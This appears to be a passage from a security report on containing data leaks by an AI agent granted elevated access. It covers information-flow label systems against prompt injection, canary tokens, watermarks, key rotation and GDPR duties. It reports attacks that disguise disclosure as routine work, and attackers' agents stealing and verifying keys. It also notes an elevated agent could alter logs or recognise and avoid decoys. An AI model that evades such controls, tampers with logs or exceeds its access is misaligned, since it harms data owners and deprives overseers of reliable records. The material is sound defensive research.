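| 14:10 | Tries to email the summary to an outside fraud-detection service | Nobody new, because the rule blocks the email |

The rule works no matter how thoroughly the agent paraphrases the row, because it compares the list of recipients with the label and doesn't depend on the text. It also works if the agent encrypts the summary with a tool that the system tracks, because the encrypted file inherits the label.

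Costa and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see what the agent sends to its model, so their system does not check those requests. If the developer hosts the model, row 17 in this example left the company at 13:00. A company that objects to this has to treat the developer as a recipient too, or run the model itself.

### What FIDES blocks, and what it costs

Costa and colleagues, all at Microsoft, built their rules into an agent planner called FIDES. It adds a second label that records whether data comes from a trusted source, so that an instruction hidden in a stranger's email cannot trigger a payment. To stop one strict item from restricting everything that follows, FIDES hides data from the main model:

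1. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context window, FIDES stores the data and shows the model only a name for it.
2. The model can pass that name to another tool, which receives the data.
3. If the task requires somebody to read the data, a separate model without any tools reads it and stores its answer under another name.
4. The main model can open a stored item, but the context window then takes on its label.

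They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of prompt injection attacks. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With checks, none did, once Costa and colleagues had excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy allowed. But the checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

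| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the failures were intended. Some banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust label forbids. In other tasks, the model confused the names of stored items or opened something it did not need. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel score to 68%, so some of the performance loss should shrink as models improve.

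The test is better evidence about planted instructions than about secrets, because FIDES hid data in the experiments based only on the data's trust label, never on its list of readers. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may also infer something about the data that led to those choices. Costa and colleagues leave this route open because closing it would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which they consider too restrictive.

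### Labels that become too strict

In the row 17 example, support staff could read the row but not the summary, because the agent had also read a login record. That restriction may be correct, but the label would be the same even if the summary never mentioned the login. Like Ohrimenko's rule for tracing copies, the system counts everything in the model's context, so labels of this kind only become stricter. After three hours of searching servers, the agent might be able to write only to a small group that excludes the people who need its warning.

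Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured how much strict rules can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Their agent writes a complete plan before it sees any data, and the system checks the labels throughout the plan. On AgentDojo, turning on the checks reduced attack success to zero but cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from trust labels, since many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information.

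Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, propose disposable branches. A branch is a temporary copy of the agent that starts with the same context and label. If the defensive agent only needs to know whether the phone number in row 17 changed after the intruder's login, it could proceed as follows:

1. The main agent starts a branch and fixes the form of the answer in advance, in this case yes or no.
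2. The branch reads row 17, and its label becomes stricter.
3. The system checks that the answer has the right form and passes it to the main agent.
4. The system discards the rest of the branch's text, so the phone number never enters the main context window.

The main agent can then continue under its old label if the company has decided in advance that such an answer is safe to release. Even a yes or no carries one bit, so 34 well-chosen questions would be enough to identify one of the 10^10 possible ten-digit phone numbers. A sensible rule would limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

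APPA checks labels before each tool runs and again when the result arrives. The first check can catch a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A monitor that considered only what the agent had already read would let that call through. When APPA refuses a call, it lists ways to make the call acceptable, such as asking an authorised person to approve that exact message, though the approval does not cover later messages.

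Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes with three models, including unprotected agents for comparison. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes with APPA's full protection. The protected agents completed 64 to 77% of tasks on a security benchmark and 87 to 91% on a set of simulated office workflows. Much of this usefulness came from APPA's branches and suggested remedies, which give agents ways around a refusal. With one model, removing the branches cut the office score from 88% to 56.5%, and removing the remedies cut it to 35%.

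Zero successful attacks in 1,320 independent episodes would put the true attack success rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence, but these episodes were repetitions of 44 task designs, so the evidence is weaker. With all three models, APPA completed fewer tasks involving poisoned memories than a simpler FIDES setup, although that setup let many attacks through when the agents' prompts encouraged them to follow embedded instructions. APPA's guarantees also depend on someone correctly describing what each tool reads and sends.

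Labels would be hard to rely on during an intruder hunt, since the agent may open files that nobody has labelled. APPA marks such data as unknown and lets the agent work with it. If the agent then tries to send out something based on that data, the system looks for a rule that can supply a label, and refuses if there is none. This is safe, but in an emergency it could block a message that the security team is waiting for.

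### Who decides whether the rule applies?

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) argues that instructing an agent not to disclose protected data and to ask for consent first is a structurally weak defense. The model decides whether a request calls for the privacy check, and it bases that decision on a conversation the attacker helps to write. The researchers obtained private data from agents by making the disclosure look like routine work, so the model never applied its instructions.

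The proposed remedy, FlowSeal, puts the check in ordinary code between the agent and its tools, so the agent cannot skip it by misunderstanding the situation. The code takes ownership labels from existing records such as document permissions, tracks what the agent has read, and intercepts every attempt to write or share. Against one of the attacks, FlowSeal cut the share of sensitive items leaked from 52.2% to 0.5%. The leaked share was at most 3.3% across all tests, and the agent still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

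FlowSeal still relies partly on a model's judgement. When the labels alone would forbid a message to an unfamiliar recipient, a separate model checks the message against the protected records to see whether it reveals any of them. That model doesn't receive the attacker's conversation, which makes it harder to mislead, but it does receive the proposed message and can make mistakes. Shim and colleagues also exclude prompt injection from their tests.

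They claim that FIDES also leaves enforcement to the model. But according to Costa and colleagues, code compares the labels before every tool call, and the model can't affect the result. The criticism does apply to agents that rely on instructions or their own judgment of what is private, and companies should not trust those agents with elevated privileges.

### Tracing a flow after the event

Labels that count every input can show that a leak was possible, but not that it happened. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines the agent's log after a run and tries to establish whether particular data reached a particular action. It looks first for exact copies, then for partial overlaps, and then for passages with similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action without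 that data.

The similarity check is meant to catch copying that ordinary text matching misses. In one test, an agent rewrites a confidential patient note in an analyst's style and puts it in a research memo. None of the note's sentences survive, but the memo still reveals the diagnosis and treatment. In another, an agent saves a financial forecast to memory and uses it in a report three days later, so NeuroTaint has to store a record of the forecast's source along with the text.

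Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of its 13 misses, repeated paraphrase or storage in memory had weakened the resemblance to the source. FIDES, used as a detector, missed 92 flows. It also raised 106 false alarms because it reported almost any path from a source to an outgoing action. The comparison is somewhat unfair because FIDES is designed to block risky paths, a use in which extra caution is acceptable.

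The even split also makes NeuroTaint's reports look more reliable than they would be if real flows were rare. It wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless scenarios, so if only 1% of an agent's runs contained a real flow, about one report in nine would be correct. That could still help in reviewing a single break-glass session, where a person will read the log anyway and wants to know where to start. NeuroTaint takes about a quarter of a second per run, but by the time it reports a flow, the agent has already sent the data.

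### Where a label stops working

A label works only where a program reads and enforces it. Inside the company, if the agent saves its summary of row 17 to a memory system that stores only text, the label is lost, and a later session can retrieve the phone number without restriction. SPA avoids this by storing each result with its label and restoring both. The help-desk system, the backup software and every other place the agent can write to would have to do the same.

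Outside the company, a label has the same weakness as a permission, because no program there has to check it. Suppose a manager approves the email to the fraud-detection service at 14:15. Even if the attached file is tagged "security staff only", an employee of the service can copy the phone number into a new file that has no tag. The company could ask the service to adopt the same labels, and a trusted supplier might agree, but a thief who received the file would ignore them.

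## What can canary tokens and watermarks reveal about a copy?

A canary token, also called a honeytoken, is a fake credential, file or record with no legitimate purpose, so any use of it is suspicious. Unlike labels, it can still work after data leaves the company, because whoever has the copy may try to use the token and thereby contact a system that the owner watches.

### From planting to alert

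Canarytokens, a service from the security company Thinkst, offers fake keys for Amazon's cloud. Canarytokens' *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* describes how they work:

1. The company obtains a working Amazon key for an account that the service monitors and that nobody uses for real work.
2. An administrator saves the key in a file called "credentials" on one server and records which server it was.
3. Somebody copies the file and tries the key, and Amazon logs the request.
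4. The service sees the log entry and sends the company an alert with the administrator's note.

Amazon's logging can delay the alert by 2 to 30 minutes, and an attacker may need less time. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an AI agent searched public code, found a real key for Microsoft's cloud, and began extracting secrets five minutes after the search started.

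Other canaries respond to different events. The decoy storage and database tables in Canarytokens' *AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* trigger an alert when anyone interacts with them, and the shared folder in Canarytokens' *Network Folder Canarytoken* triggers one when anyone opens it. The fake database backup in Canarytokens' *MySQL Dump Canarytoken* triggers an alert only when someone loads it into a database. No canary detects copying itself, because duplicating a file on one's own disk makes no network request. The closest substitute is DLP software that scans for the planted string.

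| Event | What can reveal it | When there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the original | A decoy table or folder on a monitored server | The agent opens only real files |
| Copying it out | DLP software that looks for the planted string | The agent encodes the string or uses an unmonitored route |
| Using the copy later | A fake key, or a backup that reports being loaded | Nobody uses the copy, or they do so offline |

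*WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, also warns that files designed to send an alert when opened may send nothing if the thief reads them offline.

A fake key that someone has copied but never tried looks the same to its owner as one that nobody has found. In a test by the security company GitGuardian, an AI agent searched a simulated code repository containing nine planted credentials. In every run where it investigated, the agent found eight of them, including a key that a developer had added and then deleted in the next revision. It declined to use any of them, so canaries that react only when someone uses them would not have sent an alert.

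### The odds of picking a fake

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, consider an agent that has several credentials in its context window, some of them canaries. An attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent reveal one. If there are *m* real credentials and *k* canaries, and the attacker picks one at random, the chance of detection is

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*).

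The fraction is the chance of picking a canary. The miss rate, *β*, is the chance that the detector overlooks a leaked canary. With three real credentials, nine canaries and a miss rate of 10%, the result is 9/12 × 0.9 = 67.5%. Tripling the canaries to 27 raises it only to 81%, and adding more cannot raise it above 90%.

An attacker who takes more credentials is easier to catch. Taking two of the 12 raises the chance of detection to about 91%, if the detector's misses are independent.

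The owner can also use the formula to judge how reassuring the absence of an alarm is. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder has the credentials, and assumes that such an intruder would try one at random. If no alarm follows, the chance that an intruder has them falls to about 3.5%. If the intruder would try a credential only half the time, the chance falls to just 6.9%.

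All these figures hold only if the attacker can't tell real credentials from fake ones. If he can rule out eight of the nine canaries, he chooses among three real keys and one fake, and the chance of detection drops to 22.5%, or to zero if he can rule out all nine. Chauhan and Revankar accept this limit and call the formula a simple modelling assumption.

An agent with elevated access may find such clues easily, for example by reading the company's scripts to see which key file they open. The signing key from the four-hour example is even worse suited to this defence, because the matching public key is published so that customers' computers can check software updates. Anyone can calculate a public key from a private one, so the agent could test all 12 candidates on its own machine, without contacting anybody, and keep the one that matches.

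### How the paper made and tested its canaries

To make convincing fakes, Chauhan and Revankar count how often each character follows each other character in real credentials of a given format. They add random noise to the counts so that no single credential affects them much, then generate new strings from the noisy counts. The noise limits what the generator can reveal about real credentials. They list five kinds of check for whether the fakes look real, including tests of randomness and format and a small neural network trained to spot fakes, but report no scores for them.

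They do report results for three detectors. One searches the agent's replies for canaries. Another, an activation probe, examines the model's internal calculations for signs that it is about to reveal a credential. The third adds up small leaks over a conversation. On a small set of scenarios, the text search caught a single leaked canary 99% of the time, but it did much worse on attacks from public benchmarks:

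| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search for canaries in replies | 30% | 0% |
| The same, plus a filter on incoming text | 82% | 15% |
| Activation probe | 88% | 1.5% |
| All three detectors together | 94% | 1.8% |

The paper does not break down the misses, but re-encoding probably explains some of them.

In a separate test with 50 invented conversations, attackers extracted credentials a little at a time. Canaries alone caught 6% of these attacks, and the detector that adds up leaks caught 90%. Chauhan and Revankar describe the results as preliminary. The activation probe needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a hosted model could not run it. The system also does not cover credentials that an agent passes to a tool in a structured request, which is how the defensive agent would normally use them.

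### Making fakes look local

Attackers often scan stolen files for credentials, and a scanner may recognise a carelessly made fake. In *PHANTOM*, Weinberg (2026) generates canaries that contain an organisation's own domain, service names and naming habits. A fake key for a payments company might include a comment that names the company's payments service instead of "admin" or "example.com".

Weinberg made 32 PHANTOM canaries, covering eight types of credential and four invented organisations, and compared them with 32 made from generic templates. On average, scanners would flag 13% of the PHANTOM canaries and 39.1% of the template ones. These figures measure how well the canaries are disguised, not how many intruders they would catch.

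The test is weak even as a measure of disguise. Weinberg wrote the three simulated scanners, and one of them looks for a lack of organisation-specific terms, which PHANTOM adds. The 100% "human acceptance" rate comes from a scoring rule, not from people. The recipe also puts 17 random characters after the usual prefix of an Amazon key, while real keys normally have 16. Weinberg's format check is also set to 17, so the test could not expose the mistake.

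PHANTOM generates only the text of a credential. Amazon would reject an invented key without telling the company, so each fake credential still needs a monitored account or server behind it.

### What canaries have caught in practice

On 26 April 2025, an attacker exploited a faulty automated workflow on the code-hosting site GitHub and extracted secrets from Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. According to the company's *Canary tokens* (2025), the attacker then ran TruffleHog, a tool that tests whether stolen keys work. When TruffleHog tried a planted Amazon key, staff immediately received an alert. The company plants different keys in different repositories, so staff could also tell from the alert where the attacker had got in.

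TruffleHog recognises free canary keys without contacting Amazon, so a free key would not have raised an alarm. But Grafana Labs had paid for a version that TruffleHog didn't recognise.

A year later, attackers used a stolen credential to copy all of Grafana Labs' repositories, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The copying began at 13:28 UTC on 14 May, and the security team learned of it 43 hours later from a ransom demand. The review does not mention a canary alert. Copying a repository does not use the keys inside it, so canaries like those that worked in 2025 would have raised an alert only if the attackers had tried to use them.

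The closest evidence on agents' copies comes from an experiment on AI providers. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that researchers at the security company Dragos put unique fake credentials and web addresses into nearly two million prompts between July and November 2026. These canaries later turned up, from at least three providers, in attempts to access Dragos's test systems and cloud accounts. In the most serious case, someone stole a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tested some within hours, and made tens of thousands of requests with them.

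Some of the web addresses received visits months after Dragos had sent them in a single prompt. A company that sends its agent's context window to an outside provider therefore can't treat a few weeks without a visit as proof that nobody kept a copy. An alert shows that somebody obtained the prompt, but not necessarily who, or where along the way.

Attackers' AI agents seem to check stolen keys as readily as human thieves do. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in which agents verified each stolen key before adding it to a shared pool. Amazon learned the details because the agents sent its decoy servers requests that contained their working notes.

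These individual catches do not show how many thefts canaries miss. A pilot run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with 121 organisations might have produced that figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* lists the pilot's five findings, which include the difficulty of measuring outcomes but no catch rate.

### When a legitimate agent takes the bait

Canaries rely on honest users having no reason to touch them. But an agent hunting an intruder has good reason to open almost any file, so it will set off decoys that react to reading. It has much less reason to log in with a key it finds. During the four-hour grant, the company could therefore treat read alerts as routine but investigate any use of a fake key.

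Even that rule can flag an honest agent. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a legitimate agent the correct key for a simulated records service. The agent found a fake key on a page that appeared to leak settings, chose the fake key over its own, and lost access. Ghifiardi recommends responding to such alerts with temporary restrictions, like the 15-minute block in the experiment.

The same work tested where to put a canary. In one exploratory run, a small model ignored decoys placed near a real leaked key and used the real one. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a canary, and agents used it in 19 of 20 sessions. Agents didn't steal the records in any of the 20 sessions, but they also didn't steal them when Ghifiardi removed the leak without planting a canary, so the canary's contribution was to identify the attacker.

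More capable models also trigger canaries. The security company Tracebit, which sells canaries, ran agents built on five leading models in a simulated company cloud account. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that the canary alerts went off in all cases. However, the agents were exploring widely, and an agent that already knew which file it wanted could avoid the decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying attacking agents, adds that such agents can recognise and avoid decoy systems.

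### Marks that identify a leaked copy

A canary can alert the owner to a copy before anyone has found it. The marks described below are mostly useful later, when the owner has found a suspicious file or model and wants to know whether it came from the company.

For a dataset, the simplest mark is a unique string. The company might add an invented customer with a random email address to its table. If the address appears in a file for sale, or receives mail, somebody has data from that table. A random 128-bit string would almost never occur by coincidence. However, finding the string doesn't show who made the copy or when, unless the company used a different string for each version.

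A thief can lose the mark by deleting the invented customer or by taking only part of the table. Suppose 100 of the table's 10 million rows are fake. A thief who copies a random 1% of the rows has about a 37% chance of getting no fake row, but one who copies a random 10% has less than a 1 in 30,000 chance. If the defensive agent leaks only row 17, the leaked copy has no mark.

Fake records can also expose misuse as it happens. WiP describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn more by secretly sending customers to another lender. When fake requests made up 20% of the list, they exposed all the loans the students diverted.

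Creators of AI benchmarks also put a unique string in each file so that developers can exclude the files from training data. If a model can complete the string without being given all of it, the model probably trained on text that contained it. Failure proves little, because models do not memorise all their training data, and a developer may have removed the string but kept the questions.

To find out which recipient leaked a document, the owner can give each recipient a slightly different version. Ten places with two possible wordings each allow 1,024 versions. In the customer table, the company could vary the order of rows or the invented customers without damaging real data. This cannot work for the signing key, since changing even one bit makes it a different key.

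A match shows whose version leaked, but not that the recipient leaked it, because somebody may have stolen it from them. Paraphrasing can erase the marks. Two recipients can also compare their versions and mix them. Suppose 1,000 recipients have random patterns of 40 marks, and two of them make a mixed copy by choosing at random wherever their versions differ. The copy will match each culprit in about 30 places. An innocent recipient would match in about 20, but roughly one of the 1,000 would reach 30 by chance. With 400 marks, an innocent recipient would be extremely unlikely to match as closely as the culprits.

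Model weights have room for a much subtler mark. The owner chooses *n* weights and a secret list of signs, *s*, each +1 or −1, and shifts each weight by a tiny amount, *ε*, in the direction of its sign. To test a suspicious model, the owner calculates

*T* = Σ *sᵢwᵢ* / (*σ*√*n*),

where *wᵢ* are the model's weights and *σ* is their typical size. In an unrelated model, *T* is usually between −2 and 2. In a marked one, it averages *ε*√*n*/*σ*. If the owner shifts a million weights by 1% of their typical size, *T* is about 10, which would practically never happen by chance.

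This mark survives a fair amount of further training. Random changes as large as the weights would reduce *T* only to about 7. Reordering the model's internal units can hide the mark without changing the model's answers, but an owner who has the original can usually work out the new order. The mark disappears if the thief uses the stolen model's answers to train a new model.

An owner who can compare its model's weights with those of a suspected copy often does not need a watermark, because independently trained models do not have millions of nearly identical weights. A watermark is more useful for telling apart copies of the same model. But if the company marks the weights once, every copy taken from the server has the same mark, including the agent's. To trace the leak to the four-hour grant, the company would have had to mark the agent's version separately.

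All these tests require access to the weights. If a thief only offers the model as an online service, the owner needs a mark that can be detected from the model's behaviour. During training, the owner can teach the model to give unusual answers to a secret set of questions, and later put those questions to the service. Several matching answers are strong evidence that the service uses the marked model or one derived from it. Further training can make the model less likely to give these answers, and the service's operator can block questions that look like tests. The owner can't run this test if the thief uses the model only in private.

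### What an access log can rule out

A complete log of reads narrows down what the agent could have copied, even when no mark has survived. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened the signing key and 412 rows of the customer table, but not the model weights. The company can then rule out the weights and the rest of the table, but it still cannot tell whether the agent copied all 412 rows or none.

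Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025) explains that after the 2025 intrusion, staff examined records of code changes, sign-in attempts, and access to credentials and data. An earlier update with the same title had expressed "high confidence" that the attacker had reached only five repositories. Staff had to establish this from the logs without some of the usual evidence on GitHub, because the attacker had deleted the records of the workflows involved.

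The 2026 theft shows how such a limit can be wrong. Grafana Labs detected malicious activity on 11 May and replaced the credentials it believed the attackers had taken. According to Grafana Labs (2026), staff missed one workflow's token because they had wrongly judged the workflow to be unaffected, and the attackers used that token to reach the repositories. An elevated agent could cause a similar error by altering the logs, so the company running the agent should keep them where the agent cannot write.

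A log can also help the company notice a large theft while it is happening. An expert in ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* suggests setting alerts for bulk reads and downloads and putting one or two decoy files in the same folders. An alert from a decoy suggests that somebody is looking for valuable files, and the other alerts show how much data is moving.

A log of reads does not show where the data went. The entry for row 17 would be the same whether the agent used the row's phone number to find the intruder and then discarded it or sent it to a stranger. A network log might show 2 GB leaving for an outside storage service a few minutes after the agent read the whole table. That would be strong circumstantial evidence, but if the transfer was encrypted, the log could not confirm the transfer's contents. A single row would be much harder to trace, because it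 could leave in any of the hundreds of requests the agent sends to its model.

Neither log covers what happens to the data after it arrives. By 3 June 2026, Grafana Labs had finished reviewing the stolen repositories, which included business contacts' names and email addresses. It could tell people what the thieves had taken, but its own logs could not show how many copies the thieves had made since.

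## What can an owner do once a copy is outside?

An owner who cannot recall a copy may still be able to make it worthless. In the four-hour example, the company can have customers' computers stop accepting the signing key, and then nobody can use it to forge updates. It can also make a few columns of the customer table worthless, such as account passwords, but not names or dates of birth. It cannot make the model weights worthless, though their value tends to fall as better models appear.

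A credential has value only because some system accepts it, so the owner can usually make a copy worthless by changing that system. The owner can't do this with copied personal data or model weights, because the data is still true and the weights still run on any suitable computer.

### Replacing a key, step by step

An ordinary login key is easier to replace than a signing key. Suppose the agent read a settings file that contained a key to the company's cloud storage, and the key is now in an outside service's log. Rotation would go like this:

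1. An engineer lists every program that uses the key and everything the key allows.
2. The storage service issues a new key, ideally with narrower rights.
3. The engineer gives the new key to each program and checks that the program still works.
4. The engineer disables the old key at the storage service.
5. Servers that remember earlier logins clear their caches.
6. The security team searches the logs for anything that someone did with the old key.

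The outside copy works until step 4. *Credential Revocation*, a glossary entry from the industry group NHI Mgmt Group, uses "rotation" only for issuing the replacement credential and "revocation" for disabling the old one. It warns that exposed credentials stay dangerous until both have happened. Step 5 is easy to forget. *Credential Eviction*, part of MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, lists clearing an authentication cache separately from revocation, since a server that has cached a login may keep accepting it.

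This order avoids an outage but gives the thief more time to use the key. If somebody is already misusing the key, the company should disable it first and accept that some of its own programs will stop working.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that fear of such outages is the main reason teams leave leaked keys in place. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but it also has unusual data on why step 1 is difficult. It analysed secrets that malware had collected from 6,943 machines and found that each one that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Disabling a key makes every copy useless at once, but it also breaks any program that reads a copy the engineer missed.

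### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian retests old leaks every year. Of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in public code in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian also reports that 77% of the secrets from 2025 were still valid, so owners had replaced 23% of the newest leaks but only 36% of the four-year-old ones. Owners who don't replace a key soon apparently tend not to replace it at all. The figures don't measure how much harm the surviving keys could do, and GitGuardian cautions that a valid key is not always dangerous.

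Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on websites. For *Keys on Doormats*, they searched about 10 million sites and identified 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including cloud and payment companies. The credentials had been public for an average of 12 months. That average is probably too high for leaked keys in general, because the sample included only keys that still worked in September 2025 and so left out those that their owners had quickly replaced.

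The researchers then emailed the owners and checked what happened:

| | Day of the first email | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still on web pages | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys still working | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

Within two weeks, the owners had removed half of the keys from their pages but disabled only 26%. Almost six months later, 56% still worked. Demir and colleagues consider removal alone a partial remedy, because archived copies of the page still contain the key. They attribute the later rise in exposed keys to accidents, such as a developer publishing the same key again. The two starting totals probably differ because some services blocked the researchers' checks.

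Some owners may have thought that removing the exposed copy was enough, while others may have had keys that were harmless or had too many uses to replace easily. How often owners disabled keys also varied widely by service. They disabled 55% of the Amazon cloud keys but only one key for the messaging service Telegram.

A company that has just ended an agent's elevated access is in a better position than most of these owners. If the monitor logged every read, the company knows which keys the agent read and can replace them right away, whether or not it has found any copies.

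### What a replaced key leaves behind

Disabling a key does not undo what was already done with it. Many services let a program exchange a key for a temporary token, and check only the token's signature and expiry time. If a thief used the storage key at 15:59 to get a 12-hour token, the token may work until 03:59 even if the company disables the key at 16:00. To block the token sooner, the service has to keep a list of banned tokens or change the key that signs all its tokens, which also logs everyone else out.

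A thief can also use an administrator's key to create a new account with its own password. Replacing the stolen key doesn't affect that account, so in step 6 the security team has to look for new accounts, new keys and changed permissions. The 119 GitHub credentials that Demir and colleagues found gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private, and 13 of the credentials gave administrator rights over a whole organisation. Owners don't always know how much access a key gives. One firmware developer told the researchers that his exposed credentials could only read public code, then checked and found they gave full access.

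The list of keys to replace grows quickly if one of them gives access to a store of others. An exposed key at one of the world's largest banks gave full access to the cloud services that held the bank's other secrets and its encryption keys. A company in that position would have to treat every secret in the store as stolen unless its logs showed otherwise.

Even if the company encrypts the original file again under a new key, a thief who copied the old encrypted file and the old key can still open that copy. If the thief has already decrypted the data, they can read it without any key.

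The signing key from the example is the hardest credential to replace, because the systems that accept it are the customers' computers. The company has to create a new key pair and send an update that makes each computer trust the new public key and reject the old one. If the company can sign that update only with the stolen key, a thief can send a forged update that makes the computers trust their own key instead. Careful companies avoid this problem with a separate master key, which they keep offline and use only to authorize or revoke signing keys.

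After a company revokes a stolen signing key, each computer still accepts the thief's software until it receives the revocation. If 95% of a million customers' computers update within a week, 50,000 are still exposed on the eighth day. Rejecting the old key also invalidates genuine updates that the company signed with it. The company can sign those again, or accept old signatures that carry a timestamp from an independent service. It can't rely on a date in the file itself, because anyone with the key can write any date there. The old key must also actually stop working, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when agents forged a token with a key stolen six days earlier.

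### Facts that expire and facts that do not

If a copied customer table contains passwords or payment card numbers, the company can reset the passwords and the banks can issue new cards. Other data goes out of date on its own. A list of next month's prices is useless to a competitor after the company publishes them. Addresses stay accurate for longer. If one customer in ten moves each year, 59% (0.9^5) of the stolen addresses are still correct after five years, and 35% after ten.

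The company cannot issue replacements for dates of birth, medical histories or genetic data, and these facts never expire. A record that a customer had treatment for cancer in 2019 will still be true in 2050, and it could interest an employer or a blackmailer at any time in between. Genetic data also reveals something about relatives who were never customers.

An owner can sometimes make the copied facts less useful for fraud. If a company's help desk accepts a date of birth and an address as proof of identity, it is using them as a password, and it can stop accepting them the day it learns of the copy. The customer's date of birth is still true and private, but it no longer gives access to her account. Other organisations may ask her the same questions, though, and the company cannot make them stop.

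### What the law can compel

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, puts most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Five of its provisions bear on a copy that has left:

| Provision | What it can compel | What someone can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1), erasure | A controller must erase a person's data at her request on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing | Whether the data is gone from systems that a regulator can inspect |
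| Article 17(2), published data | A controller that made the data public must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request | Whether it sent the messages |
| Article 19, recipients | A controller must tell each recipient about an erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Which recipients the controller knows of, since the person can ask for their names |
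| Article 33, notice to the regulator | A controller must report a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Whether the controller's records support its report |
| Article 34, notice to the people affected | A controller must tell people without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk | Whether the notice went out, and what it contained |

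The right to erasure belongs to the customer, so the company cannot use Article 17 to demand its table back. Suppose the agent sent row 17 to the fraud-detection service, and the customer asks the company to erase her record. If the company has to comply, Article 19 also requires it to tell the service. The service then has to decide whether it has its own lawful reason to keep the row. For example, Article 17(3) lets a controller keep data it needs for legal claims, which may cover some evidence from an investigation.

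A thief who uses the table for his own purposes would also be an unlawful controller, but a customer can hardly send a request to someone she cannot identify. Article 17(2) may not help either, because it applies where the controller "has made the personal data public", which describes a company that published a table better than one that lost it.

The duties to notify are more useful after a theft. GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* quotes Article 33, under which the 72 hours for notifying the regulator run from the moment the controller becomes aware of the breach. If the company discovers at 16:30 on Monday that its table has been copied out, it has until 16:30 on Thursday. If it never discovers the copy, the 72 hours never begin. A supplier that handles the data on the company's behalf, which the GDPR calls a processor, must tell the company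 about a breach without undue delay. ISW Legal's *Chapter 4 · Controller and Processor* quotes the accompanying duty to document each breach, its effects and the response. The regulator can use these records to check whether the company complied, but not to verify where the copy is.

These rules may become looser. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that EU member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 that would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require reports to the regulator only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. The proposal is not yet law, and negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only after its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

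Under Article 34 of the *General Data Protection Regulation*, a company need not write to its customers about a breach if encryption makes the stolen data unintelligible, or if it has since taken measures that make the high risk to customers unlikely to materialise. Resetting stolen passwords before anyone uses them might qualify. Encryption on the server would not help if the agent had saved a decrypted copy of the table. If writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort, the company must make a public announcement instead.

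A breach notice has to tell people enough to protect themselves. The EDPB's *Data breach*, published by the EU's board of data protection regulators, describes fines of €42 million for the French phone company Free Mobile and €15 million for its sister company Free. Among other failings, the companies' notices did not let customers directly understand the consequences of the breach or how to protect themselves. Free Mobile had also kept former subscribers' data for longer than it needed. If it had deleted those records in time, nobody could have stolen them from it.

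### Takedowns, certificates and court orders

If a copy appears on a public website, the company can ask the site or its hosting provider to remove it. This prevents new downloads from that address, but people who already have the file keep it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studied add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. After researchers reported leaked credentials, the credentials were removed from 107 code repositories, but the study found the same ones in more than 50 independent forks, which are copies of a repository that other people maintain.

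The legal basis for a takedown depends on the data. A copyright complaint can work for stolen source code, but it is less suited to a table of names and addresses because copyright does not protect plain facts. For that kind of data, the owner would rely on privacy law or the hosting site's rules.

If the holder is known and cooperative, the company can ask for a certificate of deletion, a signed statement that usually names the data, the devices, the method of erasure and the date. It cannot prove that no other copy exists, but someone has to look for the data before signing, and the company can claim damages if the statement is false. The certificate is more useful if it covers backups and subcontractors as well as the main system.

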